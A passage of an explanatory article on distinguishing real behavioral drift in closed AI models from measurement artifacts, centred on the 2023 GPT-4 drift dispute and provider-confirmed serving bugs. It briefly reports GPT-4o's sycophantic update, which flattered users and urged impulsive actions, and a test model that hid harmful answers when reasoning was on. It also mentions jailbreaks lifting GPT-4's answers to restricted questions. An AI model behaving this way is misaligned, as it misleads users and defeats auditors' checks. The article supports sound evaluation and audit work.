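# Telling real behavioral drift from measurement artifacts in repeated evaluations of closed AI models

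## What a claim of drift says, and what else can move a score

Drift is a lasting change in how the system behind an AI model's name responds to the same inputs. The term is mostly used for closed models, which are large language models whose weights (the learned numbers that turn an input into an output) outsiders cannot inspect. People can reach a closed model only through the provider's product, such as a chat window, or through an API, which lets their software send requests. Someone who suspects a change can do little except ask the same questions again and compare the scores. A wave is one complete run of the questions at one date, and a typical claim of drift compares two waves: the model got 82% of a test right in March and 74% in June, so it has become worse.

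A difference between two scores does not by itself show that the model's behavior drifted. A score depends on the model, but also on the software that delivers the question, the software that reads the answer, and chance. A change in score caused by one of these other factors, rather than by the system being tested, is a measurement artifact.

### From question to score

The harness, the program that runs a test, sends the model a question in fixed wording through a channel. The channel is the whole route to the model, including any text or settings that client software adds along the way. These additions can be much longer than the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) intercepted the traffic of Anthropic's command-line client. By default, the client added a 17,766-character system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text)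 and declarations of 30 tools to each question.

The serving layer sits behind the channel and consists of everything between the user and the weights. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) include in it the provider's own system prompts, document retrieval, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name. Some hosted systems also search the web, so a news story can change an answer even if the system itself hasn't changed.

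The weights then produce the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step they yield a number zₖ for every token k that could come next. The sampling code turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token at random:

P(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness enters the reply. Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no", and its raw score for "yes" is 1 higher than for "no". It then answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. In theory, the probability of the top token approaches 100% as T approaches 0, but Anthropic warned in an older API reference that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Evaluators also can no longer set the temperature on some newer models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to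 many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and the setting has no effect. Anthropic's current reference, *Create a Message*, lists an "effort" level and a setting for the model's thinking before it answers, but no temperature parameter.

The model returns free text. A parser, the part of the harness that extracts the final answer, looks for the "B" or the "yes" in it. Where a question has no single right answer, a judge, another language model, grades the reply. The harness averages the grades into one number, which can also lose information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a preliminary test of seven dimensions of alignment on deliberately altered models. Two of the dimensions showed clear shifts, but the overall score did not move.

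### What a difference between two waves contains

Let q stand for the questions as worded, c for the channel, v for the serving layer, w for the weights, p for the parser and j for the judge. The score of a wave is

S = F(q, c, v, w, p, j) + e

F is the average the harness would reach if it repeated the wave endlessly with every part held still. The term e is the chance error of this one run. Now take the first wave and swap in the parts of the second wave one at a time, noting how far F moves at each swap. The steps add up to the whole difference:

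S₂ − S₁ = Δq + Δc + Δv + Δw + Δp + Δj + (e₂ − e₁)

The evaluator observes only the left side, which is a single number, but the right side has seven unknowns. Of these, Δv and Δw represent drift, and the rest represent measurement artifacts.

The size of each step in the equation can depend on the order of the swaps. Suppose a provider retrains a model so that it puts its answers in bold type, and in the same month the evaluator rewrites the parser to accept bold type. Both orders are arithmetically correct, but the score collapses and then recovers if the weights are swapped first, and doesn't change at either step if the parser is swapped first.

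A part that stays the same adds no term of its own to the change in score, however faulty it is. Kaplan argues for judges that biases that are the same before and after a change cancel in the comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. But an unchanged part can still distort the effect of a change in another part. Suppose the model that fell from 82% to 74% was right 82% of the time in both waves, but in June began to phrase one reply in ten in a way the old parser could not read. If the harness counts those replies as wrong, and they were right as often as the rest, the June score is 0.9 × 82%, or about 74%. The parser stayed the same and the system drifted, but it drifted in its phrasing rather than in the accuracy the test was supposed to measure.

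Real comparisons mix the terms in this way. Huang compared early runs through command-line clients with later runs that sent little beyond the question. The share of replies the parser could decode differed between the two sets by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking switched off, and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The two sets also came from different dates, so Huang treats the contrast as a combined difference in channel and time and does not attribute it to either one.

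*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items daily for about a month before the November 2026 midterm elections. For most of the models, the difference between scores of presidential actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the interval lengthened from one day to 25. For Mistral's model, the difference was already 0.67 points at one day and rose to about 1.0, mostly because of a single system change in the middle of the month. Someone who compared only the first and last days would have attributed the whole gap to that change, though about two thirds of it was already present between scores taken one day apart.

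Four artifacts correspond to particular terms:

- **Prompt format** (Δq and Δc): instruction wording, worked examples and the order of answer choices can swing a score on their own, which is why the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) treats published numbers as "protocol-conditioned".
- **Sampling noise** (e₂ − e₁): random draws give different answers to the same prompt, and when Huang re-sent identical prompts days to weeks later, the answers matched between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time, depending on the model.
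- **Parsing errors** (Δp, or a fixed parser meeting a new reply format): the harness misses or misreads an answer, as could happen to one that reads the notes a model writes between tool calls, since Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that these now arrive in blocks that are empty by default, with no error.
- **Evaluator change** (Δj): a new judge, or new instructions to the old one, can grade the same replies differently, because judges make systematic errors in both directions, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

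### System, behavior, capability

Even after measurement artifacts are ruled out, "the model has changed" can mean that something in the system is different, that the behavior of interest is different, or that the model has gained or lost a capability. Behavior is what a model does on a given prompt, while capability is what it can do under suitable prompting. Reports of drift tend to conflate the three, though evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

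A system can change without any change in the behavior under test. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Readings of the model's internal state moved steadily as that share rose, but with up to three-quarters of the training set harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. This result depended on the model reasoning in writing before it answered. When Kaplan switched that reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted with the harmful share.

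A model's behavior can also change with no sign that its capabilities have. In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, a later version added explanatory text around its code, which lowered its score on a test that checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program, not whether the code was correct. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a rebuttal from that summer, relied on this distinction between behavior and capability. It argued that a chatbot gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is slow and expensive, while providers regularly repeat the cheaper fine-tuning that shapes behavior, so behavior should be expected to change more. This argument supports only a starting assumption, because a provider can change capability overnight by putting a smaller model behind an old name.

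The three claims need different evidence. Drift, as defined above, is a claim about behavior. If the test is held fixed and chance is ruled out, a change in behavior shows that something in the system, or in what it retrieves, has changed. Unchanged answers do not show that the system is the same. A lost capability is the hardest to establish, because another prompt might succeed where one failed, and the evaluator has to make a serious attempt to find such a prompt.

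### What a model name promises

Using the same model name in each request doesn't guarantee that the same system answers. Some names are pinned identifiers, which the provider says always refer to the same version. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at newer versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, the alias gpt-5.6 sends requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI later points the alias at a different model and the answers change, users of the alias will see drift caused by that switch.

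The format of a model's name is an unreliable guide to whether the name is an alias or is pinned to one version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is pinned, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation.

Providers also differ in what they promise to keep fixed. In a 2023 statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI told API users that it would make no changes affecting a pinned model's outputs. Anthropic promises only to keep an identifier's weights and configuration fixed. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which Anthropic says occasionally produces "minor differences" in behavior. In the equation, pinning sets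 Δw to zero but lets Δv vary. In measurements from 2026, both behavior and backend identifiers changed under pinned names.

### Who needs to know, and what outsiders can see

Outside evaluators cannot inspect a hosted system to find out why its score changed. They have its outputs, any metadata the provider attaches, and the public documentation, as Ristea and Mavroudis set out. The documentation may list the parts that can change but not when they change. James Zou co-authored the 2023 GPT-4 study, yet Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that he and other outside researchers could only speculate about the causes of its results, draw on their own tests and extrapolate from other machine-learning tools.

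Developers mostly need to know about a model's behavior on their own prompts. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described to Scientific American how a developer comes to trust a certain behavior and builds an application on it, then the behavior changes unannounced and the application starts to misbehave. That the model still has the underlying capability is little help to that developer.

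Researchers who want to reproduce a result have to know whether they are testing the same system. If a replication fails, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may differ, or the system may have changed while keeping the same name, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that without a stable reference nobody can tell which. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for dated versions of GPT-5's non-reasoning model for this reason. The user did not mind the built-in system prompt staying secret, as long as the model's behavior did not change after results were published.

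Safety auditors have the same problem, with more at stake. A certificate is supposed to hold until the system changes. When auditors can't tell from the model's name whether it has changed, they must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later interaction as possibly with an uncertified system. They also care about capability, because a model that starts refusing a dangerous request it used to answer has improved in behavior but may be just as able to answer under another prompt.

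### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can mistakenly report drift or fail to detect it. False reports mislead the people who rely on the model. After the GPT-4 study, some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Its behavior had changed, but the reports were wrong to treat this as a loss of capability, and readers had no way to know that. When an evaluator misses drift, people keep relying on an earlier assurance that may no longer hold. A reasoning model like the one Kaplan trained could pass its safety test in the default configuration, then give harmful answers for an operator who turns the reasoning off to save money.

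For a given amount of data, reducing false alarms means missing more real drift, and vice versa. Suppose the difference between two waves varies by chance alone, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluator who reports drift whenever the difference exceeds 4 points will raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons of an unchanged system and miss a true fall of 4 points half the time. Raising the threshold to 6 points cuts false alarms to about 0.3%, but the evaluator will then miss the same 4-point fall 84% of the time. Reducing both errors requires a less noisy measurement, usually one with more questions.

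The finding "We found no drift" is therefore incomplete on its own. Kaplan asks how large a change any such report could have missed. With the noise in this example, even if two waves had identical scores, the true score could have risen or fallen by up to about 4 points, at the usual 95% confidence level.

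## The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied having degraded it. The software developer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. On July 18, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, reported in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. A day later, a post that Digital Trends reproduced drew the popular conclusion that GPT-4 was "getting worse over time, not better."

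Some coverage misreported even the raw result. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 had recognized one number, 17077, as prime in 97.6% of attempts. That number was only the paper's example, and the percentage came from 500 different numbers, of which GPT-4 got 488 right in March and 12 in June.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and two of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered all four through its API at the same time, so anyone could ask the old and new versions the same questions. The researchers sent each question as a plain user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. The first version of the paper had four tasks. Revisions in August and October 2023 brought the total to eight, each with 50 to 7,405 questions.

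Because the snapshots had different names, both sides agreed that the system had changed. They disagreed about whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or only a tendency to behave in a certain way.

### A test on which every answer was yes

The 500 primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models invent evidence for wrong answers. The primes were chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer was always "yes" and a wrong answer would usually come with a false factorization that the researchers could check. This design worked for that study but is unsuitable for comparing accuracy, because a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks and one that always answers "no" gets none, whether or not it can identify primes.

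Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. In the revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves), drawn uniformly from the same range. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, which Price (2024) announced in *Journal Article*, contains the same results.

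The revision includes confusion matrices, which show how often a model gave each answer to each kind of number. In March, composites that GPT-4 labelled correctly made up 35.2% of the 1,000 questions. Half the questions were composites, so GPT-4 got 70.4% of them right (35.2 / 50). The same division gives the other rows below. The last two rows show simple rules for comparison.

| Model or rule | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Balanced score |
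|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

If π is the share of primes in the test, and a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies on primes and on composites, the score is

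A = π·a₁ + (1 − π)·a₂

A model that always answers "composite" gets every prime wrong (a₁ = 0) and every composite right (a₂ = 1), so it scores 1 − π, the share of composites in the test set. That is 50% on a balanced set and zero on a set of primes. The June snapshot of GPT-4 came very close to doing this, calling 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7% because of an addition error).

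The formula also shows how strongly the reported decline depended on the choice of π. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On a random sample of them, the accuracies in the table would give GPT-4 about 73% in March and 89% in June, so the same two snapshots would have suggested that GPT-4 was getting better at math. A balanced set is less misleading, though 50% is still an arbitrary mix. The quantity a₁ + a₂ − 1 does not depend on the mix, and it is zero for any model whose answers don't depend on the number it is given. It fell from 0.68 to 0.02 for GPT-4 and rose from about zero to 0.52 for GPT-3.5.

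The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* said that GPT-3.5 correctly identified 7.4% of primes in March, as Fortune reported. This conflicts with the matrix in the August revision, where correctly identified primes make up 7.4% of all 1,000 questions, or 14.8% of the primes. GPT-3.5 got more than 85% of the primes wrong by either figure.

### Were all four models guessing?

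Narayanan and Kapoor's second, more ambitious objection was that none of the four snapshots actually checked whether a number was prime. They tested the snapshots on their own set of 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", with the pattern reversed for GPT-3.5. In their view, all four were guessing and were "equally awful", and fine-tuning had only changed which answer they guessed.

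If that held for the revised test too, the March version of GPT-4 should have scored near 50% on it. It scored 84.0%.

Most of this gap can be traced to the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded every product with a factor below 30, to block shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all 16,907 composites in the range, about 67% of which can be identified by their last digit because they are divisible by 2 or 5. Only 906, about 5%, have no factor below 30. A random sample of 500 would contain about 27 of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor used, so the two tests hardly overlap.

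The rule in the last row of the table exploits those easy cases. It scores 83.7% on the balanced set, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. It would also wrongly classify all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites as prime, which is nearly what they observed, so a single shallow rule is enough to reproduce both results.

That doesn't prove GPT-4 had this habit. It caught 352 of the 500 composites, about 15 more than the rule would be expected to catch, but random sampling could easily produce that gap. It can't have been reliably checking for divisibility by 3 as well, since that would have caught about 82% of the composites instead of 70%. Sorting the answers by each number's smallest prime factor could settle the question, and Chen and colleagues released all of their data.

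The transcripts support the same conclusion, though not uniformly. Asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed every prime up to its square root and then stated, without doing any division, that none of them divided it. Chen and colleagues read eight such transcripts and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. In some of them GPT-4 did write out quotients. In the one it got wrong, GPT-4 wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder" and that dividing it by 11 gives 393 with a remainder. Both divisions are exact, so either one shows that 4323 is composite, but GPT-4 concluded that it was prime.

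The critique was right about the first version of the paper, and "guessing" fairly describes the June version of GPT-4 on both sets of composites. The word is too strong for the March version, which could tell many easy composites from primes. The June version lost some of that ability under this prompt, but it may have lost little more than the habit of checking the last digit.

### The missing steps

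The prompt asked the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's replies averaged 638.3 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change.

In May, before the June snapshot existed, Zhang and colleagues had published a reason to expect that answering before reasoning would matter. When they asked questions directly, GPT-4 began its reply with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, then justified that answer. A model that answers first has only the computation for a single token to determine whether a number is prime, and they argue that this is too little for large numbers. GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 primes wrong when asked directly, but only 37 wrong when "Let's think step by step" was added to the question.

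Chen and colleagues ran both of their math tasks with and without the instruction. The second task, new in the revision, asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

| Task and model | March, without steps | March, with steps | June, without steps | June, with steps |
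|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-4 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 32.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

(For GPT-3.5 on primes in March, the running text of the paper still gives a gain of 6.3 points from the instruction, where its table has a loss of 0.9. The table agrees with the matrices.)

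GPT-4's score on primes fell by 32.9 points with the instruction but only 8.6 without it, so about three quarters of the larger drop corresponds to the instruction losing its effect. On happy numbers the whole drop does, since without the instruction the June version scored slightly higher than the March version.

The happy-number task is also the best evidence that GPT-4's written steps helped it reach its answers. The correct answer was 1 for about a third of the questions, so always answering "1" would have scored about 33%. In June GPT-4 gave that answer about three quarters of the time and scored 35.2%. In March it scored 83.6%, which it could not have done just by looking at the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the first version of the paper, which did not include this task.

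None of this shows whether the June version could still do the task. It had stopped responding to one wording of one instruction, and nobody in the dispute searched thoroughly for a wording that worked. The closest attempt was a quick rerun by a programmer who posts on GitHub as m9e. With a system message describing the model as an expert mathematician and the temperature set to 0, June's GPT-4 got about 60% of 100 primes right instead of 2.4%, and March's still got over 90%. This is weak evidence because the questions were again all primes, so the gain may only reflect a weaker tendency to answer "composite".

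In the same rerun, both versions of GPT-3.5 scored close to perfect, including the March version that had done so badly in the paper. Part of the reason may be how each side extracted answers from the replies. The March version tended to open with "[No]", work through the divisors and conclude that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the opening answer. m9e used another model to extract the answers, and if that model went by the conclusion, it would have marked the same reply correct.

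### When the format is the finding

The coding task used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against its own tests. The prompt asked for the code only, and the researchers submitted each reply unedited. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

The June version wrapped its code in triple backticks, which chat windows use to format code. When Chen and colleagues revised the paper, they removed everything that was not code from the replies. The March version's score stayed at 52%, and the June version's rose to 70%. GPT-3.5 fell from 22% in March to 2% in June on raw replies, but went from 46% to 48% on cleaned ones. The cleaned results therefore no longer showed that programming had got worse, and they are only weak evidence that it improved. GPT-4's increase from 52% to 70% is nine problems out of 50, with a 95% interval of about −1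 to +37 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

The researchers did not accept that this made the original result a mistake. James Zou told VentureBeat that if a company's software relies on a model's output and the model suddenly behaves differently, "this can actually break your entire stack". The prompt had asked for only code, and a program that passed the reply straight to Python would have worked in March and crashed in June. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed. This defense supports a claim about whether the model still works with existing software, but not the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at writing code, which is how many people read the 10% figure.

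Developers affected by the changes could avoid them by staying on the old snapshot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*, OpenAI kept the March versions available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned. The company also conceded that a new version could do worse on some tasks even when most metrics improved.

On another task, formatting helped raise GPT-4's score, and the paper's abstract reports the rise as progress. The researchers ran a question-answering agent from LangChain, a popular software framework, on 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-4's rate of exactly matching answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. But the agent could read a reply only if it followed a set pattern, with a named action and then text. In the paper's example, the March version correctly worked out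 that two politicians were both Democrats but put the answer in the wrong form, so the agent returned a parsing error. A score of 1.2% from a model as strong as GPT-4 should have raised suspicion of the parser first. Chen and colleagues give parsing failures as one explanation but don't say how many there were, so it is unknown how much of the 36.6-point rise reflects better answers.

The agent result also fits poorly with the paper's general theory that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, because the June version followed a format instruction that the March version had ignored. The theory's most dramatic support comes from a test in which GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets about 200 paper abstracts, and its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still bracketed its answers, but it capitalized the first letter, and the scoring counted that as a failure.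 Other results are harder to dismiss. When users asked GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Both versions handled single formatting instructions about equally well, but performance fell by 24% when GPT-4 had to both remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word.

### Opinions, refusals and small differences

On the opinion survey, the researchers ran the same model version twice, which they should have done throughout. The survey had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed between the two versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Chance therefore accounts for a few points of the 27%, and the rest is a real difference between the versions.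 The response rate barely reflects this difference, since it rose by only about two points.

GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June, when it began replying that an AI has no personal opinions. This drop is large enough to rule out noise without a repeat run.

The researchers also asked 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer, and labelled the replies by hand, so parsing errors can't explain the results. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. When the researchers put the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions), it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but this is a guess, since different weights could produce the same refusals. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 answers to 8 is small enough that it could be due to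 chance.

Scores on the last two tasks changed by a few points. On 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 went from 86.6% to 82.1%. About 41 of its answers changed, and it lost about 15 more correct answers than it gained. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, an imbalance that large would occur about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence among sixteen comparisons of two models on eight tasks. On 467 visual puzzles, which the models received as grids of numbers, GPT-4 went from 24.6% to 27.2%. According to the paper's text, more than 90% of the replies were identical, but according to the caption beside it, more than 60% were different.

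| Task | Reported change | Artifact or real change behind it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | GPT-4 fell from 97.6% to 2.4% | Artifact of the question set: every correct answer was "yes" | GPT-4 switched its usual answer from "prime" to "composite" |
| Primes and composites (revision) | GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1% | Real change: no written steps, and "composite" almost every time | A loss under this prompt, perhaps only of a last-digit check |
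| Happy numbers | GPT-4 fell from 83.6% to 35.2% | Real change: no written steps, and mostly the answer "1" | A large loss under this prompt; capability under other prompts unknown |
| Code | GPT-4 fell from 52% to 10% | Real change of format: backticks around the code | Breakage for software that expects bare code; no sign of worse programming |
| Question-answering agent | GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8% | At least partly an artifact: the agent could not parse March replies | Better fit with the agent's format; any gain in answering unknown |
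| Yes or no in brackets | GPT-4 fell from 99.5% to 0.5% | Artifact of strict scoring, triggered by a capital letter | A trivial change of style |
| Opinion survey | GPT-4 answered 97.6%, then 22.1%; GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers | Real change, well above the 2.8% and 7.0% from repeat runs | Both findings |
| Sensitive questions | GPT-4 answered 21%, then 5% | Real change, in hand-labelled replies | More refusals by GPT-4, with or without the jailbreak; GPT-3.5's rise may be chance |
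| Medical exam | GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.1% | Possibly a small real change | Weak evidence of a decline |
| Visual puzzles | GPT-4 rose from 24.6% to 27.2% | Chance could explain it | No established change in accuracy |

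## Establishing which system was measured

The two versions of GPT-4 in the 2023 dispute had different names, but most evaluators who suspect drift have tested under a single model name on two dates. A shared name doesn't guarantee that both waves reached the same system, so they have to establish that before asking why the score changed.

Providers have sometimes answered complaints by saying that a model's weights have not changed. In April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a file that never changed, that every server loaded the same file and ran the same software, and that "we don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). This argument holds only while all the servers run the same software and nothing between them and the user changes. Within about two years, Anthropic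 had confirmed two series of faults that broke those conditions.

### Changes that providers have confirmed

By August 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. That month users began to report bad replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced them to three bugs in its infrastructure. The model names stayed the same throughout.

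From August 5, one of the bugs sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to an unofficial condensed copy of Anthropic's own report, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share was much lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted message usually went to the wrong server too.

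On August 25, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and syntax errors appeared in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The last bug was in the sampling code. Sorting every possible token by probability is slow, so Anthropic's servers used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable ones. On TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token from sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 to get stable answers gave evaluators little protection. Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens at that setting in December 2024 and added a workaround, which happened to hide the deeper bug. In late August 2025, it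 rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on factors such as which operations ran just before it, so the same prompt could succeed in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed all of this. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations also seem to have been run in the wrong place, since Anthropic promised to fix the problem by running them continuously on the production systems, where the misrouting had happened. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations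 that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

An outside evaluator could easily have missed the routing bug as well. If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers the score on those requests by d points, the average falls by f × d. If misrouted replies scored 20 points lower, the average would have fallen by 0.16 points in most of August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. By chance alone, the difference between two waves of 500 questions with scores near 80% has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so even a wave run entirely in that hour would probably have looked normal. Many users could still have complained while benchmark scores stayed flat, because each request was another chance to hit the fault. At 0.8% per request, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of hitting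 it at least once. Over the whole episode, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

In a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic planned to rely on more evaluations when its sampling code apparently had no unit tests (automatic checks of a single piece of code). The way evaluations dilute a rare fault supports his objection, because a unit test can target that fault directly. However, outsiders can't run unit tests on a provider's servers.

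Evaluators can read the provider's incident log, but it may be incomplete for weeks. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs, neither in Opus 4.1, and said the company was still monitoring reports about that model. It added Opus 3 to the list on September 12. An evaluator who had tested Opus 4.1 on August 26 and checked the log on September 9 would have found no confirmed fault. Anthropic did not publish the full account, including the fault that affected the model on August 26, until September 17.

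Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three client-side changes in Claude Code and two related products, and reports that the API was not affected.

| Change in Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Models | Tests that would not have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Any test that set the effort itself |
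| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Any test that opened a new session for each question |
| New instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The evaluations Anthropic ran before release |

The change in effort was deliberate, since high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic announced it inside the product, and most users kept the new default. The deletion of reasoning came from a bug in an optimization that Anthropic meant to run once, when a user returned to an old session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning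 suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which is one reason Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the word limits. The harm appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Whether these changes count as drift depends on what the evaluator claims to have measured. They are drift in Claude Code, which includes the client and did behave differently for weeks. If the claim is about Opus 4.6, the same change in score would be a measurement artifact from the channel. Running the same questions through the API on the same days would have separated changes in the client from changes in the model.

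Anthropic attributed both episodes to the software around the model, whereas OpenAI changed the model itself. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback when it adjusted the model's default personality. It began rolling the update back on April 28.

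The label "GPT-4o" was the same before, during and after this four-day episode. A test run once a month had about a 13% chance of falling within those four days, so most people testing monthly would have missed the episode and reported stability. The few who caught it could have mistaken a brief fault for lasting drift.

### When a name is a stable reference

Ristea and Mavroudis use the GPT-4o episode as one of two motivating cases. The other is xAI's chatbot Grok, which drew regulators' attention around the start of 2026 for generating sexualized images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy, so an auditor can't connect the problem to the version meant to fix it.

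What these names lacked is what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. Let r(i, x) be the configuration that a request under the name i reaches in the circumstances x. The configuration includes the weights and everything in the serving layer that could matter to the result. The name i is stable over a context C if

r(i, x) = s for every x in C

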